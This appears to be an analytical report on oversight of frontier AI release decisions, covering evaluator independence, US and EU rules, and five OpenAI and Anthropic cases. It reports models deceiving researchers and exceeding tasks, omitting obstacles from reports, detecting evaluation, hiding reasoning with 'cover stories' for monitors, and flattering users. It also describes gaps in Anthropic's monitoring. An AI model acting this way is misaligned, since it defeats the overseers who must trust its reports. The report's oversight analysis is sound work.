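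METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had only the evidence in the report. The custodians may have been right, but they could not have known it from their staff's written case. Part of METR's later evidence was that nothing bad had happened since the release, and nobody can have that kind of evidence before making an irreversible decision.

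This review shows that an outsider can find mistakes and publish them. But METR had no power to delay anything, and its review came out in May, about three months after the model.

Anthropic also had Claude Mythos 5 review the August 2026 Risk Report, much as it did with the draft safety assessment of Mythos 5.1. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing that its author was a Claude model. Disclosing this conflict of interest was honest but did not remove it.

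### How independent the evaluators are

Since October 2026, METR has had a team of six inside Anthropic, with company equipment, desks and access similar to that of staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive details. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues for this kind of access because tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development, and because many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in the idea, since it hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound.

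Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

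Anthropic's own rule is narrower. It excludes relatives, partners and housemates but allows friends, former colleagues and people who share an office building. Kwak argues that regulators come to adopt an industry's outlook through the kinds of ties it allows. A stricter rule would leave fewer qualified reviewers, because few people can evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. METR's criticism of the February report also suggests that reviewers on friendly terms with a company can still be frank.

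Money seems a smaller problem for METR, which raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess. The rule is harder to apply to Accenture, a consulting firm that will also place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, and some of its engineers are training in a program Anthropic funds. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see.

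Embedding could also expose evaluators to the model. METR's team can use Anthropic's internal tools, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes as AI tools. The evaluators need to see how staff work with Claude. But if they also use Claude to search records and draft findings, their agreement with the company's custodians will be weaker evidence that the custodians are right.

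### Google DeepMind and the treatment of persuasion

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gives less detail about who decides. If a model reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release. Earlier versions gave examples of such bodies, including an AGI Safety Council. The framework does not name the people who decide, and it has no rules about their shareholdings or their use of the model. These people work for a company that sells the model, and no outside trust or nonprofit committee can overrule them.

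On manipulation, however, Google DeepMind has gone further than OpenAI. In September 2025 it added a threshold for models that could be misused to substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. It also began to address models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down, which a model could do by swaying the operators, among other ways.

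OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risks in the first version, from 2023. The company now handles it through other means, such as rules against using its models for political campaigning or lobbying. Those rules restrict customers, so they would not cover a model's effect on OpenAI's own safety staff.

Even Google DeepMind's threshold is mainly about someone misusing a model against other people. A company could use thousands of volunteers to test whether a model reaches it and never check whether the officials reading the results had been influenced too. Still, if a model reached the threshold, that would be good independent evidence that its custodians should not rely on its advice about its own release.

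### State laws in the United States

Williams and Freund note that companies' safety frameworks became a basis for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. This may help explain why the laws share some of the frameworks' gaps.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe how they use outside evaluators, and follow what they have published. They must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and may not retaliate against them. Developers do not need the state's approval to release a model, and the state can fine them only after they have broken the law.

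The law does cover one kind of influence by a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and these include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This is probably the closest any US state law comes to the safety chief's problem. In that case, though, every sentence in the chief's summary was true, and nobody noticed anything to report.

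Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

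An annual audit is better for checking procedures than individual decisions, because a company may release several models between audits. Auditors could check whether the company recorded its thresholds before testing, whether the right people approved each release, and which of those people had relied on the model. But an auditor with no financial ties to the company may still use its model to review the records, so financial independence does not rule out exposure to the model's influence.

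### European rules

The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name and requires that people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to stay aware of it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act generally also requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Some AI systems used in hiring, policing and credit count as high-risk. A model that summarizes a safety report for the company that built it normally would not, so the safety chief has less legal protection from automation bias than a recruiter who uses AI to sort job applications. Being aware of the bias may also not be enough to prevent it, as the experiments on warnings showed.

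A separate code of practice helps developers of the most capable models meet their duties under the Act. Under the code, both the company and qualified independent evaluators should test these models. A company can go without the independent evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code also calls for companies to give the staff who assess risks the independence and incentives to do so without bias.

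The code requires companies to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which it defines to include distorting the beliefs of high-stakes decision-makers. The people who approve frontier models clearly belong in that group, so a regulator could reasonably ask a developer whether its model might manipulate the developer's safety committee. But the code addresses manipulation of decision-makers in general, and it does not require companies to test their own custodians or keep them away from a model's account of itself.

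The European Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, which is a stronger power over a release than any of the three states has. Its AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the industry, and its officials may use the same models as everyone else.

### The missing rule

None of these policies, agreements or laws specifically requires anyone to find out whether a model has influenced the custodians who rule on it. Nor do they require a custodian to disclose having used the model, to record a judgment before reading its advice, or to hand the decision to an unexposed reviewer. Companies may have unpublished internal practices, but outsiders cannot check them or hold a company to them.

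Some existing rules could cover the problem with small changes. OpenAI's board could treat reliance on a model as a relationship that may compromise a director's judgment. Anthropic could extend its conflict rules from outside reviewers to the two people who decide, and have those rules also cover exposure to the model's account of itself. Illinois auditors could check the records. The table lists the protections each body now has under the published rules.

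| Body | Power over a release | Protection against money | Protection against social pressure | Protection against influence by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | May consider only the mission | Chair is not on the company's board, but the other members are | None |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Make the decision | None in the policy | Staff can report breaches anonymously | None |
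| Anthropic's board | Must approve if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | None in the policy | Receives regular updates on reported breaches | None |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve in the same cases as the board; appoints directors | No shares or part of the profits | Chooses its own members, but founders and employees together can overrule it | None |
| Anthropic's outside reviewers | None, but they can publish criticism | No financial interest in Anthropic | No relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic | None |
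| Google DeepMind's governance bodies | Must find the safety case adequate | None in the framework | None in the framework | A threshold for harmful manipulation, but no rule for the people who decide |
| European Commission | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | General rules on officials' conflicts of interest | None specific to AI | None in the AI Act for its own officials |

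## Five decisions to release, withdraw or withhold a model

Outsiders can partly reconstruct five decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made between April 2025 and November 2026 to release, withdraw or withhold a model. Two were about OpenAI's GPT-4o, which affected both outcomes because people liked it. In the other three, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the model influenced the people who decided.

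### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

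OpenAI had combined several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs up. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard tests of the model's behavior generally gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while but had no test for it in its launch process. The company launched the update on the basis of the favorable results, despite the testers'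 concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The model influenced the decision through its users. Experiments on sycophancy showed that people tend to rate flattering answers highly, so a flattering model produces favorable evidence about itself. OpenAI also relied on users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to decide whether to launch it, so the trial could not catch an error that came from relying on that approval in training. Trying the update on a hundred times as many people would have given OpenAI a more precise measure of how much they liked it, but would not have shown why they did.

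There is no sign that the model flattered the people who made the decision. The testers who noticed a problem had talked to the model at length, which is a reason to let some people who have used a model judge it. But these testers were looking for faults, while a custodian who uses a model for daily work is mostly trying to get the work done.

OpenAI does not say who made the decision. Outsiders don't know how many testers had doubts, whether anyone argued for a delay, or whether there was a deadline. OpenAI's account is fairly credible because it is embarrassing, but a company may find it easier to blame its measurements than to admit it was in a hurry.

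The checks after the launch worked much better. OpenAI spent the weekend watching how people used the update. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers look good and the only evidence of a problem is testers' impressions. This gives testers' unease more weight, but someone still has to decide how much unease is enough to block a launch.

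### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some described it as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February.

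Altman announced the reversal, but it is not clear who else took part in the decision. The evidence was mainly the complaints. Some were unrelated to attachment and came from people who had built their work around GPT-4o and received no warning. Giving these users more time was reasonable whatever OpenAI thought of the model.

Attachment can affect a custodian directly, as described earlier, but here it affected customers, who then put pressure on the company. A model can therefore influence a custodian who feels nothing for it, even without planning to. A rule removing every custodian who was fond of GPT-4o would not have reduced this pressure.

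OpenAI also had a commercial reason to restore the model, since unhappy subscribers can cancel. It restored the model only for people who paid, which fits that explanation, but it may just have been limiting the expense of running an old model. Outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart without knowing how many subscribers left or threatened to.

By early 2026 the pressures had changed. Users and bereaved families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicides or reinforced delusions, and the share of ChatGPT users choosing the model had fallen to 0.1%. That was still probably hundreds of thousands of people, and they were presumably among the most attached to it. If GPT-4o was harming some of them, the reversal exposed them to it for another six months.

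OpenAI could wait until most users had moved on. But a custodian who found that a popular model was dangerous would have to halt it while people were still attached to it, and some of the loudest objections might come from the people it had influenced most.

### Anthropic's unreleased Model 2

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published a Risk Report that disclosed a model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff already used the model "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no current plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains and does not intend to release.

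Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capability index. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), estimates the difference at about a month of progress. The gap was larger on a test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of these and Mythos 5 on 50.3%, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would manage about 85%. Model 2 was therefore especially good at Anthropic's own work, which would make it hard for Anthropic to give up.

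Anthropic made two decisions about Model 2, one to withhold it from customers and another to let staff use it. Withholding it is weak evidence of caution. Mowshowitz suggests that the company may have considered the model too dangerous or feared that it would speed up competitors, but that it may also have been too specialized to sell.

The decision to use Model 2 internally received less scrutiny than a public release would have. Anthropic formally reviews a model before staff start using it, and it first gave Model 2 to a limited group in places with better controls. But this review is much shorter than the one for a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of the model. The Next Web reports that by the time of the Risk Report, Model 2 had not gone through the full set of tests that precede a release.

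Companies often use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and rules about external deployment may not cover the risks of that use, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

Using a model internally makes the people who decide about it less independent in two ways. When they discuss whether to allow internal use, they or their teams stand to benefit from a better tool, and no outside customers are involved. Once it has begun, they depend on the model more each month, so it becomes harder to stop using it. Anthropic's researchers also used Model 2 to generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If Model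 2 tended to drop caveats, later models trained on that data might do the same, including ones the company releases.

Anthropic monitors how its models behave during internal work, but its system is poorly suited to detecting influence on custodians. It uses older Claude models to look for signs of problems such as sabotage or deception, and it skips steps in which the model does not use a tool. Mowshowitz notes that the monitors would presumably not detect an attempt to persuade the user in such a step. The system also excludes some kinds of work other than coding. If the safety chief in the invented case had asked for the four-page summary in an ordinary chat, the monitors would probably have missed it. Anthropic keeps logs of most unmonitored work, so an investigator could look at the chat later.

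The clearest sign of a model's influence on the Risk Report is a push toward caution. Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the draft and described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, and it objected to Anthropic removing all details of an incident that the model considered especially informative. It also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the estimated risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said it would have liked more time to address the first two in more detail, but published the report anyway.

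These criticisms show that Claude was not simply flattering the company, but it may still have missed something important, and the public cannot judge the incident that Anthropic removed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked outsiders to review the report but had not done so by the time of publication. Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer had used Model 2 while considering its risks.

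### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed the release of one model, GPT-6 Astra, that summer. In early August it said it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking capabilities, so it expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It later confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. It released the model on September 3 after strengthening its protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

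The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone than earlier models to deception and to exceeding its instructions while pursuing a task.

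Jain gave the reasons, but it is not clear who made the decision, or whether the Safety and Security Committee used its power to halt a release. If managers stopped the release after seeing bad results, the company's internal process worked. The outcome would be much stronger evidence that the committee can resist commercial pressure if it overruled managers who wanted to go ahead.

OpenAI probably had less to lose by withholding the model than it would have had a few months earlier. It had released GPT-6 Astra in the same month, followed by the Sol and Luna models, so it had new products to sell. Withholding the model could also improve its reputation, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer and Altman had called for the industry to slow down. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* noted that other industry leaders were warning about the risks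 too. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with its only new model, though none of this makes it wrong.

The phrase "didn't quite meet the bar" suggests the model was close to acceptable, so it is encouraging that OpenAI still decided not to release it.

Gangwar reports that OpenAI found in internal tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had tried to deceive its researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. The model was not necessarily trying to win its own release. But the tests caught a model whose deception was clumsy enough to be noticed, and a more skillful deceiver would have given custodians more reassuring results.

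In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company should not be responsible for that decision. If a government decided instead, custodians would face less financial pressure, but the model might still influence them.

### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, less than two months after shelving its predecessor. According to the company's announcement, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. The system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, also reported more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was evaluating it.

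A model that omits obstacles from its reports is a particular problem for people who rely on those reports. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The custodians could also reason that a model about as safe as GPT-6 Astra would add little danger, because customers already had Astra. That is a fair argument for one release, but if a company used it every time, each model would only have to match the last, and nobody would ask whether the last one was safe enough.

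OpenAI's researchers said that Codex had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the system played a part in this case at least as a tool. It is not known whether the system also helped custodians interpret the test results, who made the final decision, or whether the gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra made the decision-makers more eager to release its successor.

On November 24, Mills reported for Axios in *Scoop* (2026) that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources described debates in which some wanted to keep such models inside the companies and others wanted to stop training new ones. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit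 before safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, so the article shows that serious disagreement exists but does not show how common it is. It is also about unreleased models in general, so it is not evidence that the people who approved GPT-6.2 Astra ignored a warning about that model.

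OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, and added, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." That applies to custodians too, because if companies stop releasing their strongest models but keep using them, only people who use those models every day will be able to judge them.

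### Whether staff could object

Employees may take their worries to a reporter because they do not trust the company's internal channels. Three disputes at OpenAI in the second half of 2026 affected how safe it seemed to object there.

The earliest concerned the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job.

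Who now sees all of the evidence matters more than whether OpenAI "disbanded" the team. Specialists may examine each risk better if it is their only responsibility. But if Jain is the only one who puts their findings together, a shift in Jain's judgment would do more damage than the same shift in one member of a team. OpenAI still withheld GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, which is modest evidence in favor of the arrangement.

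In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they respond to several allegations circulating about them.

Balesni, Korbak and Wang deny leaking information to a news site about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they say he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. They say he believed senior managers supported this work, kept his own managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had access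 to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she had asked the IT department to remove her access, accidentally opened a sensitive message before it did so, and told the executive within minutes.

These are the researchers' own explanations, and they cannot settle the dispute alone. A company has to protect confidential information, and deliberate leaks or reading an executive's private email would normally be grounds for dismissal. The researchers say that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that conduct OpenAI had treated as normal a month earlier now seemed to be a reason to fire people. They do not claim in the letter that OpenAI fired them for opposing a release.

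That effect could occur even if OpenAI was right about the facts. An employee who does not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, and the simplest precaution is to have fewer. Silence from staff then gives a custodian weaker evidence that a model has no serious problems. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety organizations. Such rules would protect staff and make it easier for the company to show that it had not punished anyone for dissent.

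They also urged OpenAI to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. On November 16 the company announced that staff from four outside organizations would become "embedded assessors". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of the promise.

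Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for such programs exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

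Access to models and training processes could help assessors find technical problems even if nobody has permission to talk to them. It helps much less when an employee thinks a custodian has misjudged the results, because the company would learn of any conversation with the assessors. Three dismissals a month earlier, partly over contacts with outsiders, would make that employee more hesitant to speak. Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger on this point because METR's team works alongside staff.

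### What the cases have in common

The table separates the model's influence from ordinary pressure, and shows whether a check worked in each case.

| Decision | Influence by the model | Commercial or social pressure | Whether a check worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Strong evidence, through users' ratings | Users' approval; any deadline is unknown | Not before release; quickly afterward |
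| Return and retirement of GPT-4o, 2025–2026 | Strong evidence, through users' attachment | Protests and the risk of losing subscribers | No sign of one |
| Internal use of Model 2, August 2026 | Plausible, because staff used it heavily | Benefits to the company's own research | Partly; the company disclosed criticism, but there was no outside review |
| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None known; tests caught its deception | A planned launch, but also a reputation to repair | Yes, though it is unclear whose |
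| Release of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Unknown | Probably competition and the gap left by GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown |

The two cases with strong evidence both involved the public, perhaps partly because such influence is easier to see. Users' ratings and protests leave records that a company has reason to discuss. If a model's summary had swayed an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic, the decision would look like any other to outsiders. If models had influenced the custodians in all three of the later cases, and outsiders had a 10% chance of detecting it in each case, there would be about a 73% chance that they detected none (0.9³).

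GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can stop a model before release, and the flattering update is the best evidence of how a sound warning can be overruled. The safety staff had poor test results for Astra in September 2026, whereas the testers of the April 2025 update had only an impression that conflicted with favorable numbers. A case in which a custodian's judgment has shifted is more likely to resemble the April 2025 one, because colleagues may sense that something is wrong without being able to measure it.
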